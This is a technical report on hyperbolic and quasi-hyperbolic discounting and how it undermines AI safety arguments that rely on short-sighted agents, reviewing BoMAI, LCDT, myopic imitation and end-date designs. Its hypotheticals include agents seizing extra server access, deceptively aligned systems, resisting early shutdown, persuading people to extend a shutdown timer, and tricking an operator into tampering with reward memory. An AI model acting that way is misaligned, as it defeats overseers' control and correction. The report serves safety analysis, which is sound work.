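# Hyperbolic and Unstable Discounting in Safety Arguments That Rely on Short-Sighted AI

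## What discounting is, and how a short horizon is meant to make an AI system safe

Discounting means giving a reward less weight the later it arrives. Economists use it to describe how people trade consumption today against consumption next year, and machine-learning researchers build it into systems that learn from reward. Some AI safety arguments also rely on it. Deceiving an overseer, gathering power and tampering with supervision mostly involve giving up some reward now to get more later. A system that gave later rewards no weight would have no reason to do this, and some researchers have hoped to make AI systems safe that way. Giving later rewards little weight can lead to quite different behaviour from giving them none, so precise definitions are important here.

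### An agent and its rewards

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system (the *agent*) by scoring what it does. For example, a coding agent might repair bugs in a company's software. At each *step* it reads a bug report, writes one patch and receives a *reward*, a number between 0 and 1 that combines automated tests with a reviewer's score. An *episode* lasts twenty steps, after which the software returns to its starting state and a new episode begins. The agent's *policy* is its rule for acting. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines a policy as a mapping from histories (all the actions, rewards and observations so far) to actions. Training searches for a policy that yields more reward.

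Now suppose the agent can spend its first step widening its own access to the company's servers. The patch due at that step is worse as a result, which lowers the agent's reward by 0.3. With the extra access, each of the 19 remaining patches scores 0.05 higher, for a total gain of 0.95 before discounting. Whether the agent prefers this plan depends on how much weight it gives at step 1 to later rewards, such as the extra 0.05 at step 15.

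### The discount function

The *discount function* is the weight w(n) that an agent gives now to a reward n steps later, with the present step weighted 1. The agent ranks its plans by the weighted sum of their rewards:

r₀ + w(1)·r₁ + w(2)·r₂ + …

*Exponential* discounting, which some papers call geometric, multiplies the weight by the same constant γ (gamma), the *discount factor*, at every step, so that w(n) = γⁿ. At the extreme, γ = 0, only the present step counts. Reinforcement learning nearly always uses this form. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, give three reasons for discounting: it keeps the sum finite when a task has no end, it favours short paths that save time and energy, and the weight can stand for the probability that the task is still running. On the third interpretation, exponential discounting means that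 the task has the same chance of ending, 1 − γ, at every step.

Neither rationality nor observed human behaviour requires discounting to be exponential. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) traces the exponential form to the economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed it in 1937 because it was tractable and stressed how arbitrary its assumptions were.

*Hyperbolic* discounting uses weights of the form w(n) = 1/(1 + kn), where a larger k means a steeper initial drop. The shape comes from both economics and animal research. Ainslie (1975), in *Specious Reward*, credits the economist Robert Strotz with a curve that falls rapidly over short delays and more gradually over long ones. Strotz wanted to explain why people's preferences change over time even when they have learned nothing new. Chung and Herrnstein proposed hyperbolic functions in the 1960s to describe the results of animal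 experiments. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* takes the version with a single k from the psychologist James Mazur.

Sound reasoning can also lead an agent to discount hyperbolically. Suppose a reward may vanish at a constant rate that the agent doesn't know. The longer the reward survives, the lower the agent should estimate that rate to be. Schultheis and colleagues show that, for a suitable prior belief about the rate, the reward's expected chance of survival follows a hyperbolic curve.

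*Quasi-hyperbolic* discounting uses the weights 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on, which drop sharply after the present step and then decline exponentially. Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) took this function from Phelps and Pollak's model of altruism between generations and applied it to one person's conflict with their later selves. The function keeps the main quality of hyperbolic discounting and most of the mathematical convenience of exponential discounting.

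AI work also uses two other forms of discounting. A *constant horizon* gives full weight to the next H steps, including the present one, and none to later steps, so H = 1 is equivalent to gamma = 0. A *fixed lifetime* gives full weight to everything before a set date and none to anything after it, so the window shrinks as the date approaches.

The table compares weights for the first three functions. The weights were calculated for this report, with β and δ set to the values in Laibson's illustration.

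| Discount function | Delay 0 | Delay 1 | Delay 2 | Delay 10 | Delay 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, gamma = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential, gamma = 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| Exponential, gamma = 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.00003 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.011 | 0.0011 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.6, δ = 0.99 | 1 | 0.594 | 0.588 | 0.543 | 0.220 |

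The agents in the second and fourth rows both cut the value of a reward by 90% if it comes one step late, so someone who only offered them a choice between "now" and "next step" could not tell them apart. At delay 100, the exponential agent's weight is effectively zero, while the hyperbolic agent's weight is about 40 times that of the apparently patient agent with gamma = 0.9. This happens because the hyperbola has no single discount factor. With k = 9, the ratio between one weight and the next is 0.1 at the start, 0.91 between delays 10 and 11, and 0.99 between delays 100 and 101 (own calculation).

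A discount rate of zero can also mean opposite things in economics and in the safety literature. For economists, the rate measures how fast the weights fall. Laibson defines it as the proportional decline of the discount function, which for an exponential is log(1/δ). A rate of zero then means no discounting, so the agent cares about a reward in a thousand years as much as about one today. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a post about building safe AI from short-sighted agents, uses "a time discount rate of zero" for the opposite case, an agent with gamma = 0. This usage probably comes from reinforcement learning, where teachers often call gamma itself the discount rate.

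### Time consistency

An agent is *time-consistent* if its later selves rank the remaining plans as its earlier self did. Hyperbolic discounters are not. Take the agent with k = 9 and offer it 1 unit of reward at some step or 2 units one step after that (own calculation):

- If the smaller reward is available now, it is worth 1 and the larger one is worth 2/10 = 0.2. The agent takes the smaller.
- If the smaller reward is 10 steps away, it is worth 1/91 ≈ 0.011 and the larger one, at delay 11, is worth 2/100 = 0.020. The agent plans to wait for the larger.

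Only the delay to the two rewards has changed, and by the same amount for both. An agent that makes its plan at delay 10 will still prefer the larger reward at every step down to delay 1, where it values the larger reward at 0.105 and the smaller at 0.100. At delay 0 it switches to the smaller reward. If an observer had asked about its plans at any earlier step, the agent would have said that it would wait for the larger one.

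An exponential discounter cannot reverse its preference this way. It values the larger reward at 2γ times the smaller one at every distance, so it always waits if gamma is above 0.5 and always takes the smaller reward if gamma is below 0.5. Quasi-hyperbolic agents do reverse, but only for some pairs of rewards. With β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, an agent choosing between 1 unit and 2 units one step later prefers to wait whether the choice is immediate or distant. If the larger reward is 1.5 units instead, the agent takes the smaller reward when it is immediate (1 against 0.89) but plans to wait when it is 10 steps away (0.54 against 0.81).

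People behave like this too. Lattimore and Hutter give the standard example, in which many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward* reports that 34 of 36 subjects switched from the larger, later reward to the smaller, earlier one as both delays shrank. This is good evidence about humans, but it doesn't show that any trained AI system discounts hyperbolically, so taking hyperbolic discounting seriously in AI requires a separate argument.

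The general result is older than the experiments. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when a person who keeps reconsidering his plan would go on confirming it. His answer was that the weights must fall at a constant rate, which he called "the harmony case". The reasoning is short. Someone deciding in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958 will confirm the division in 1957 only if the relative importance of the two years is the same from both standpoints, and with weights that depend on delay alone, only an exponential keeps every such ratio fixed. (Strotz also saw that a person who foresees the conflict may pay to bind his later self.)

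The condition that weights depend on delay alone is important. Lattimore and Hutter let the discount function change with the agent's age and prove a more general result, that an agent is time-consistent exactly when the weights it uses at each later time are proportional to the ones it started with. An agent with a fixed lifetime is time-consistent because its cut-off date never moves, but an agent with a constant horizon is not, because its window slides forward with it. This matters because a short sliding window is a natural way to picture a "short-sighted" system.

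In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can cash in once, at any step, and the payoff grows with waiting, from 1/2 at the first step to 2/3 at the second and 3/4 at the third. With a horizon of two steps, the agent sees that waiting one step beats cashing in now, so it waits. It faces the same comparison at every later step, so it keeps waiting and never collects anything. Lattimore and Hutter add that serious trouble like this seems rare in game-playing programs that search to a fixed depth, presumably because most strategic games don't have that reward structure. They also prove that small departures from consistency, such as rounding errors in an exponential, reduce the agent's payoff only slightly by its own original standard.

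Gamma = 0 is an edge case that technically fails the proportionality test, because a step has weight 0 until it arrives, when its weight becomes 1. But the agent's earlier and later preferences don't conflict, because at earlier steps it had no preference about later ones.

### The safety argument

With these definitions in hand, the basic argument takes a few lines.

1. Deception, power-seeking and tampering with oversight cost the agent something at the step where it does them: reward it could have earned on its task, or a risk of immediate punishment.
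2. What the agent gets in return arrives at later steps.
3. The agent chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of rewards, and its weight on every later step is zero.
4. The return therefore adds nothing to the sum, while the cost counts in full.
5. So the agent does none of these things.

An agent accepts an immediate loss c in return for later gains g₁, g₂, … only if c is smaller than w(1)·g₁ + w(2)·g₂ + … For the coding agent, c is 0.3 and each of the 19 gains is 0.05. With gamma = 0.9, the weighted gains come to about 0.39, so the agent takes the server access. With gamma = 0, they come to 0, so it writes the patch (own calculation). Only gamma = 0 makes the agent ignore later gains of any size, because with any positive weight, a large enough gain would outweigh the loss.

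*Open Problems with Myopia* describes deception as "sacrificing reward now for reward later" and illustrates it with a toy environment in which pressing a button gives the agent +1 reward in this episode and −10 in the next. An agent that refrains gives up reward now for reward later, and in that limited sense it behaves like a deceiver, so the designers want an agent that reliably presses. If each episode counts as one step, pressing is worth 1 − 10·w(1), where w(1) is the agent's weight on the next episode, and the agent presses whenever that weight is below 0.1. The hyperbolic agent with k = 9 has a weight of exactly 0.1, so it is indifferent between pressing and refraining.

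The post's main example is an agent that imitates a human and cares only about imitating well at the current step. Such an agent would never give its user an oversimplified plan just to make the user's next actions easier to imitate.

The argument covers only harmful actions whose rewards reach the agent late. An agent that seeks approval at the present step still has a reason to manipulate the person who gives it, if the manipulation works within that step. Short-sightedness also does not correct a mistaken goal. The post imagines an imitator that watches a human buy paperclips, concludes that humans like to acquire paperclips, and converts the universe into paperclips.

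### Myopic training and myopic agents

The third step of the argument is a claim about how the agent makes decisions. Developers directly control only its training, and the two can have different horizons. *Myopic training* reinforces each action using only the reward from that step, or from a few steps. A *myopic agent* gives no weight to later steps when it makes decisions. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training from what it calls myopic cognition, and says that the training might produce myopic cognition but is not sufficient for it.

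The gap comes from a difference between what an agent receives and what it wants. The post uses "reward" for the number that the training environment hands out and "utility" for whatever the agent is internally trying to maximise. Suppose two coding agents are both trained with each patch reinforced by its own score alone. One cares only about the score of its current patch. The other wants to stay in service for years and has worked out that writing good patches keeps its developers from retraining or replacing it. Both write the same good patches and earn the same rewards, so training does not favour the first over the second. Safety researchers call the second kind *deceptively aligned* because it behaves well in training for the sake of a goal that it would pursue differently once it could. Its own time preference differs from the discount factor of 0 in the training code, and may not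 be exponential at all.

The example doesn't show how likely training is to produce the second agent. A long-range goal plus the reasoning that links it to good patches is a more roundabout route to the same score, and training may seldom find it. But one commenter on the post thought that instilling myopia through behavioural incentives was likely to be "extremely difficult, if not impossible", at least without a better understanding of which solutions training favours. He thought developers would probably have to constrain the mechanism inside the agent as well as its behaviour. According to the post, nobody yet had a precise account of myopic cognition, so the third step of the argument depends on a property that its proponents could not fully define.

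## Stating what the safety argument assumes about time

The claim that a system "is myopic" is of little use to a reviewer on its own, because it leaves out how long a step lasts, how much weight later steps get, and why anyone should think the trained system uses that weight. Researchers have also used the word for designs with quite different horizons. A reviewer can compare most of these designs using one number, and most of the checking concerns that number.

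### The test inequality

The number is the *total future weight* W, the sum of the weights that an agent gives to all later steps:

W = w(1) + w(2) + w(3) + …

If an action costs c now and adds the same amount g to every later reward, the earlier condition for taking it becomes

c < g·W

With exponential discounting, W = γ + γ² + γ³ + … The terms after the first add up to γW, so W = γ + γW, which gives W = γ/(1 − γ). W is 1 when γ is 0.5, 9 when γ is 0.9 and 99 when γ is 0.99. Raising γ by only 0.09, from 0.9 to 0.99, makes the agent willing to give up eleven times as much now for the same lasting gain.

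If the software in the coding agent example no longer returns to its starting state, the agent keeps benefiting from server access. With the same loss (0.3) and gain (0.05) as before, the agent takes server access if W is above 0.3/0.05 = 6. For an exponential discounter, this means a gamma above 6/7, or about 0.857 (own calculation).

None of this helps unless the harmful action has some downside for the agent (c > 0). If c = 0, an agent with W = 0 is indifferent between taking the server access and leaving it alone, so the outcome depends on how it breaks ties.

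If W is positive, the argument also needs a limit on rewards, since a large enough future gain would otherwise outweigh any immediate loss. When every reward lies between 0 and 1, no later step can gain more than 1, so the agent never gives up more than W in immediate reward for later gains. With gamma at 0.1, for example, W is about 0.11 (own calculation), so the agent rejects any action that loses more than that in immediate reward, however much it would gain later.

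### Four forms of short horizon

The proposals use four kinds of horizon. The last column applies the test to the coding agent (own calculations).

| Form | Weights on later steps | Total future weight | The coding agent takes the server access if |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step only | 0 | 0 | never |
| Rolling window of M steps | 1 for the next M − 1 steps, then 0 | M − 1 | M is 8 or more |
| Fixed deadline | 1 until the deadline, then 0 | the number of steps left | more than 6 steps are left |
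| Small positive gamma | γⁿ | γ/(1 − γ) | gamma is above 0.857 |

The rolling window and the fixed deadline are the constant horizon and the fixed lifetime of the previous section, with M in place of H. With a rolling window, W never changes. With a fixed deadline, W falls to zero as the date approaches, and the agent has most to gain from a power grab right at the start. (A later section checks whether each form is time-consistent.)

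Terminology doesn't reliably separate these forms. *Open Problems with Myopia* calls an agent with gamma = 0 "time-limited myopic". *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, a 2021 forum post, uses "time-limited myopia" for an agent that plans within a fixed horizon. W is 0 for the first agent and M − 1 for the second, which could be in the thousands.

The LCDT post gives a pessimistic view of rolling windows because nobody knows how to choose the window length, M. The window must be long enough for the system to be useful but too short for it to gain from deception. The safe length also depends on the system's abilities. A one-day window rules out a deception that takes a week to benefit the system, but a more capable system might benefit within an hour.

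A gamma means little without the length of a time step. *We should probably install cheaply satisfied preferences within AIs* suggests giving an AI a preference for keeping a tungsten cube on a particular desk, discounted at 21% a year. Half the utility then comes from the first three years and half from all the time after that. In yearly steps, gamma is about 0.79 and W is about 3.8. In daily steps, gamma is about 0.9994 and W is about 1,580 (own calculation). Such an AI is not short-sighted in any strong sense, because half the weight falls after year three. The proposal relies more on people being able to satisfy the preference with few resources, and its drawback is that they have one more preference to manage.

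The phrase "one step only" has the same problem. It rules out a great deal if a step is a single patch, but an agent whose step is a month-long project can still deceive its overseer in the first week for a benefit in the third.

### Proposals that look one step ahead

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed *approval-directed agents* in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The agent's horizon is a single action, although the overseer may think about the distant future when rating it.

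Christiano was mainly worried about agents with slightly wrong goals, which have a reason to hide the mistake from anyone who might correct it. He expected mistakes in approval-direction to do less harm. If the overseer rates actions carelessly, for instance, the agent behaves carelessly too, and people notice. However, the agent's decisions are only as good as the weaker of its own judgement and its overseer's. In chess, it plays the moves its overseer thinks are good, even when it could find better ones. MONA, which has its own section below, builds on a similar idea. Filan (2025) describes it as myopically optimising actions against a human's sense of whether they are generally good.

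Another approach is to have the agent imitate a trusted decision-maker. In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, Evan Hubinger (2021) gives the example of HCH, an imagined human who can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. The agent's only goal is to produce the action closest to what HCH would do. It may have to reason about events years away to find that action, but its goal does not depend on how those events turn out. Hubinger wants this to rule out deception.

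Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected that the most important tasks require reasoning about effects over long periods. For example, a nanoscale system has to work coherently over hours and days, so whatever produces a successful design must, as a whole, have reasoned about those effects. Hubinger agreed that the reasoning has to happen somewhere, but held that it could serve the goal of imitation. Another commenter, dxu, answered that an imitator accurate enough to copy a far-sighted process's competence would also copy its deceptions. Hubinger accepted this and said that developers should not imitate anything deceptive. He also conceded that imitating HCH was probably not powerful enough for such tasks, so developers would need a stronger objective that was still safe.

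The exchange separates the claim that W = 0, which concerns only the imitator's own motives, from claims about the motives of the process it imitates, which need their own argument. At one point Hubinger also says that the agent is still myopic in the sense of being non-deceptive, "the only sense that we actually care about". A safety argument can't define myopia that way without assuming its conclusion. His other definition, an objective that concerns only the agent's action, leaves a reviewer something to check.

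Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the action with the best causal consequences. An agent using LCDT, short for "Lonely CDT", does the same, except that it assumes its present decision has no causal effect on any other agent's decisions, including those of its later self. Deceiving someone usually means changing what they will do, and an LCDT agent assumes it can't change that.

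One of the LCDT post's test problems shows the effect. An agent earns a point for each round in which it makes the same choice as a human. If it fails to match in every round but the last, the human will copy its final choice, and that certain match is worth more than the points it gave up. A CDT agent therefore fails on purpose, while an LCDT agent tries to match every time because it assumes its early choices don't affect the human's last one.

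LCDT sets no time limit, so W can be arbitrarily large and no row of the table fits it. It treats g as zero for any gain that depends on influencing another agent's decision. Other gains still count, and according to the post, an LCDT agent might start a paperclip factory if it expected its later self to carry on the work.

This makes the agent much less useful. An LCDT agent can't even ask a person to open a door, because it believes asking would make no difference. It also needs a world model that labels every agent. If the model represents a person as a mechanism without labelling any part of it as an agent, the protection against deceiving that person disappears. Loosening the rule doesn't seem to help either. The post describes a variant that lets the agent's influence pass through one other decision before cutting it off, and even this variant deceives in the matching problem.

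### An agent that cares only about its current episode

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) gives the most detailed argument of these proposals. Its agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), adds up its rewards until the end of the current episode and ignores everything after that. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text output and enters a reward. Each episode has a time limit, but opening the door ends it early, and any remaining steps automatically earn 0.

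Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, want to rule out an agent that takes over the world to control its own reward. They call an agent "unambitious" when changing the outside world doesn't help it control its reward. Their agent, BoMAI, can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then the episode is over and it has received all its rewards.

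Of the four forms, BoMAI has a fixed deadline that resets with each episode. In a twenty-step episode, its W is 19 at the first step, well above the 6 at which the coding agent takes the server access (own calculation). BoMAI would take an advantage like that if it could find one inside the room. The sealed room makes the deadline useful by ensuring that the gains from outside power arrive too late to count.

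BoMAI also has a reason to deceive its operator, because it earns reward for answers that seem correct to the operator, whether or not they are. Cohen and colleagues accept this because they don't regard it as dangerous. An operator who found a faulty answer could, for example, ask in the next episode for the best argument against a new proposal. So "myopic" agents of this kind may deceive their operators, which Hubinger's imitator is meant to avoid.

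An agent with a short horizon can still be wrong about what its reward is. The computer stores each reward in memory, and BoMAI might come to believe that the stored number is the reward. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this belief fits the agent's experience as well as the correct one does. BoMAI could then try to trick the operator into starting a process that would alter the memory after the door opens. An event after the deadline would influence what the agent does now, even though the agent gives later episodes no weight. This is a *leak*, a route by which later outcomes affect a system that was meant to ignore them.

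To deal with this, Cohen and colleagues make BoMAI favour models of the world that need little memory to predict an episode. Tracking changes outside the room during an episode should take extra memory, so the agent should come to favour models in which nothing outside changes until the door opens. They prove that, with a severe enough penalty on memory, BoMAI very probably settles on harmless models and keeps using them. The proof assumes that accurate but harmful models always need more memory than the true one. To support this assumption, they cite game-playing programs, where the better performers use more memory in larger environments. That is fairly weak evidence about a system that models people and computers, and they present it only as a proof of concept.

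The guarantee also holds only in the limit, so it doesn't cover BoMAI's behavior in its early episodes. Nobody can build BoMAI as specified, because it would have to simulate the whole world along with many alternatives. A practical version would still give up the ability to act on the outside world during a task, because its safety depends on working in a sealed room.

### Agents with a fixed end date

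An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. As Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" (quoted in Conitzer 2026). In 2022 David Dalrymple (davidad) suggested giving AI systems a fixed end date. Tom David, in *All of Tom DAVID's Comments + Replies*, quotes a slogan for this kind of design, "Instead of building in a shutdown button, build in a shutdown timer," and asks what would stop the system from persuading people that respecting the timer is a bad idea.

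A "fixed deadline" can be a date in the agent's preferences or the moment a timer goes off, and only the first gives the agent no reason to extend its run. If its preferences give no weight to anything after 1 June, it gains nothing by persuading people to let it run until July. But if its preferences cover everything until the timer goes off, each extra day counts in full, and a short conversation that delays the timer could gain it thousands of steps of reward.

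Even the first design needs a trustworthy clock, because an agent that can make its clock run slow can give itself a longer horizon. The short speculative post *Can time preferences make AI safe?* applies this design to an *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions. The oracle's utility drops to zero after a set date and stays there. The post suggests timing this with a local physical process that the oracle can't alter, perhaps radioactive decay. One participant in the wider forum debate proposed a space probe that broadcasts cryptographically signed timestamps.

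The oracle is meant to avoid large deceptions, which take time to set up and longer to produce a benefit. If the end date comes before the benefit, the deception is worthless to the oracle. The post speculates that the oracle might even reveal such a scheme to its operators if doing so gave it some utility before the end date. The argument doesn't rule out a deception that benefits the oracle before then.

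The agent still has a reason to resist being switched off early. If its deadline is Friday and someone turns it off on Tuesday, it loses three days of reward. This incentive is strongest at the start of the run, when operators know least about the agent and may most want to stop it, and it weakens as the deadline approaches. Another drawback of a fixed end date is that the agent has no reason to pursue projects whose benefits come after that date. It may also use up resources that people will need later.

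Conitzer discusses the more radical option of making being turned off the AI's primary goal. That removes the motive to stay on, but the AI might then act against people who could turn it back on. The same worry came up in the forum debate, where a defender of time limits replied that the reward for switching off need not depend on staying off.

### Three premises to check

Taken together, these proposals suggest three premises that a safety argument should state separately:

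1. The total future weight is zero, or below a stated bound, for a stated length of step.
2. It stays the same over time. For a fixed deadline, this means that the date never moves, although W falls as it approaches.
3. The trained system really makes its decisions with this weight.

| Proposal | W is zero or bounded | It stays the same | The trained system has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval-directed agents | by definition | argues, relying on the overseer | mostly assumes |
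| Myopic imitation | by definition | argues, citing LCDT | assumes |
| LCDT | limits influence on agents instead | argues, on toy problems | assumes, but sketches a possible check |
| BoMAI | by its formula | argues from the room and time limit | true of the ideal algorithm only |
| Oracle with an end date | by definition | assumes a reliable clock | assumes |
| Tungsten-cube preference | by its formula | assumes | assumes |

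Most of the proposals satisfy the first premise by definition, so a reviewer should spend more time on whether a harmful action could pay off within the horizon. The BoMAI proposal addresses that question most fully, and its answer depends on a sealed room.

Arguments for the second premise mostly concern changes that the agent might choose to make to itself. Christiano expected an approval-directed agent to stay that way as long as its overseer disapproved of changes to how it makes decisions. The horizon then depends on the overseer, who might well approve a longer one if it gave better results. The LCDT post considers problems in which the agent can rewrite itself, and concludes that an LCDT agent would be indifferent to doing so. Indifference alone doesn't rule out self-modification, so the post adds that the agent will probably do nothing because that takes the least effort. Hubinger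 thinks that self-modification is fairly easy to prevent and cites LCDT as evidence. None of these arguments rules out developers changing the weight by accident when they train the system further.

The third premise has the least support. BoMAI satisfies it only because its decision rule is part of its definition, and Cohen and colleagues say that practical systems would need their own "analysis and justification". The LCDT post says that its diagrams show what the agent values, not a training process. It suggests that a stronger version of the theory might let overseers check whether a system decides this way, but such a check would miss systems that are short-sighted in some other way.

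Christiano saw part of the difficulty in 2014, when he warned that developers who search through possible agents and judge them only by how intelligently they behave may find a capable one but have very little control over how it uses its abilities. The debate under Hubinger's post also shows how easily people confuse training with the trained system. Hubinger uses "myopia" to mean a property of the agent's goal, but one commenter, Edouard Harris, restates it as removing long-term dependencies from the training feedback. Developers can confirm from their training code that the feedback has no such dependencies, but not that the agent's goal is myopic.

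## Working out what a hyperbolic discounter would do

A reviewer could confirm that a system puts very little weight on the next step and still be wrong about its long-term plans. Exponential discounting sets every weight with a single discount factor, so an agent that is impatient about the next step is impatient about every delay. But an agent with hyperbolic or quasi-hyperbolic discounting can turn down almost every offer to wait and still favour a plan that takes many steps to produce its reward.

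### A plan that looks good until its first step arrives

A quasi-hyperbolic agent with β = 0.1 and δ = 0.99 weights reward one step away at βδ = 0.099, so it would give up at most 0.099 units of reward now for one unit at the next step. In choices between reward now and reward at the next step, it behaves exactly like an exponential agent with γ = 0.099.

Now offer both agents a plan that costs 1 at the next step and yields 0.05 at every step after that. The coding agent might, for instance, neglect its bug reports for one step to get server access that improves all its later patches. Seen from now, the quasi-hyperbolic agent values the gains at

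0.05 × 0.1 × (0.99² + 0.99³ + …) = 0.05 × 0.1 × 98.01 ≈ 0.490

The cost is only 0.099, so the agent favours the plan. When the step arrives, the cost counts in full and the gains have hardly changed, so the agent declines (own calculations):

| | Quasi-hyperbolic agent | Exponential agent, gamma = 0.099 |
|---|---|---|
| One step before: cost | −0.099 | −0.099 |
| One step before: gains | +0.490 | +0.0005 |
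| **One step before: total** | **+0.391** | **−0.098** |
| When the step arrives: cost | −1 | −1 |
| When the step arrives: gains | +0.495 | +0.005 |
| **When the step arrives: total** | **−0.505** | **−0.995** |

The reversal happens because β shrinks everything after the present step by the same proportion. While the loss and the gains are both in the future, β cancels out, and the agent judges the plan the way a patient agent with γ = 0.99 would. Once the loss is in the present, β shrinks only the gains.

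This agent approves a plan in advance but rejects it when the time comes to act if the cost is between 9.9 and 99 times the gain per step. The lower bound is the agent's total future weight, W = βδ/(1 − δ), and the upper bound is δ/(1 − δ), which doesn't depend on β. Lowering β, which makes the agent look more short-sighted, therefore widens the range of plans that it approves only in advance, although it also makes the agent care less about them. With β = 0.001, the agent values the plan above in advance at 0.004 instead of 0.391 (own calculation).

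This is a problem for the first premise of the basic safety argument, which says that harmful actions leave the agent worse off at the step where it takes them. If the agent can launch a process now that disrupts its work even one step later, it faces the +0.391 version of the choice and goes ahead.

### Weights with no finite sum

The agent above has a W of 9.9, but for a pure hyperbolic discounter, W is infinite. *Function-coherent gambles* (2025), a paper on choice under uncertainty, gives the hyperbolic discount rate at delay t as k/(1 + kt), which falls as the delay grows. At long delays, the weights fall so slowly that their sum has no upper limit.

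Suppose an action loses an agent 1 unit of value now and gains it 1 unit at every later step. A hyperbolic agent with k = 9 takes the action if it expects the gains to last for about 5,400 steps. An exponential agent that also gives the next step a weight of 0.1 never takes it, because it values a gain of 1 at every later step, for ever, at only 0.11. For the hyperbolic agent, the gains take 60 steps to outweigh an initial loss of 0.5 and about 44 million steps to outweigh a loss of 2 (own calculations). If a step lasts a second, 5,400 steps take an hour and a half, and if a step lasts a day, they take almost fifteen years.

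The missing limit on total weight therefore matters more for some agents than for others. The original server-access plan, with a cost of 0.3 and a gain of 0.05 per step, needs a total weight of 6. A hyperbolic agent with k = 9 would need around 10²³ steps to reach that total, which is longer than any system will ever run, while one with k = 1 would need 615 steps. An exponential agent with the same one-step weight as the k = 1 agent, 0.5, has a W of 1, so it would never take the access (own calculations).

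A reviewer can't conclude that W is bounded just because the weights fall towards zero. Lattimore and Hutter point out that hyperbolic discounting is the only commonly used form whose weights have an infinite sum. Their proof that a best plan exists covers it only in environments where expected rewards dwindle over time. They suggest raising the hyperbolic weights to a power slightly above 1, which makes the sum finite but not necessarily small. With k = 9 and a power of 1.01, W is about 10.9. A hard end date makes W much smaller. Over a twenty-step episode, the ordinary hyperbolic weights with k = 9 add up to only 0.38 (own calculations).

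### Naive and sophisticated agents

The quasi-hyperbolic agent's behaviour depends on whether it foresees that it will change its mind. A *naive* agent assumes that its later selves will rank the options as it does now. At every step, it values starting the plan now at −0.505, starting in one step at +0.391 and starting in two steps at +0.387, so it schedules the plan for the next step. When that step comes, it makes the same comparison and postpones the plan again, so it never starts (own calculation).

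*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) reports a simulation that produced this behaviour. The agent had full knowledge of a simple environment. At any step it could take a reward of 4, or it could spend six steps working towards a reward of 1,000. At one hyperbolic setting, the agent planned at each of 200 steps to take the small reward now and start towards the large one on the next step. It never started, and it earned 792 in total when it could have earned 33,000. Under the paper's formula, larger parameter values should make the agent less patient, but the reported agents become more patient. The simulation is therefore good evidence that endless postponement can happen, but it doesn't reliably show which settings produce it.

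A *sophisticated* agent knows that its later selves will disagree with it. In the main example, this knowledge doesn't lead it to carry out the plan, because each self would rather drop the plan than give up reward for it. But the agent does value a *commitment device*, which is anything it can do now that binds what it does later. It would give up as much as 0.391 units of reward now for a device that guaranteed the plan, about four times what it would give up for a full unit of reward at the next step. The naive agent would give up nothing, because it expects to carry out the plan anyway.

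When plans require less sacrifice, foresight alone can be enough. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) gives the standard example. Someone must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and miss that week's film. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, in that order, and the person gives everything after the present week half weight.

- Someone with time-consistent preferences writes the report in week 1 and misses the worst film.
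- A naive person compares this week's film with half the value of next week's, puts the report off every time, and misses the best film in week 4.
- A sophisticated person works backwards. In week 3 they would put the report off, because losing 8 now is worse than losing half of 13. So in week 2 the real alternative is missing the week 4 film, which counts as 6.5. Missing a film worth 5 is better than that, so they write the report in week 2.

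The naive person eventually finishes, but only because the report is compulsory. An AI system's harmful plan usually isn't compulsory, so a naive agent can put it off indefinitely.

The same reasoning applies to the server-access plan with the original cost of 0.3. The quasi-hyperbolic agent values taking access now at 0.195 and taking it at the next step at 0.460. A naive agent therefore postpones forever, even though it would rather act now than never. A sophisticated agent realizes that it can't rely on its later selves to act promptly. It would rather act now than wait more than 86 steps, so some self takes access within that time. The table shows how the outcome depends on cost when the gain is 0.05 per step (own calculations).

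| Cost when carried out | Naive agent | Sophisticated agent, no commitment device | Sophisticated agent, cheap commitment device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.0055 | acts at once | acts at once | acts at once |
| 0.0055 to 0.495 | postpones for ever | acts, perhaps after a delay | commits to acting at the next step |
| 0.495 to 4.95 | postpones for ever | never acts | commits to acting at the next step |
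| Above 4.95 | rejects the plan | rejects the plan | rejects the plan |

Lattimore and Hutter treat the later selves as players in a game, with one player for each step. A plan is sophisticated if no single player would gain by departing from it, which game theorists call a subgame perfect equilibrium. In their cash-in example, an agent with a two-step horizon waits forever and earns nothing unless it is sophisticated. A sophisticated agent has two such plans, which are to cash in at the first odd-numbered step or at the first even-numbered one. The first self prefers the second plan because its payoff is 2/3 instead of 1/2. They prove that at least one such plan always exists under their assumptions, but there may be several with different payoffs, and the theory doesn't specify how the selves would settle on one. So an evaluator who knew the agent's exact weights might still be unable to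 predict what it would do.

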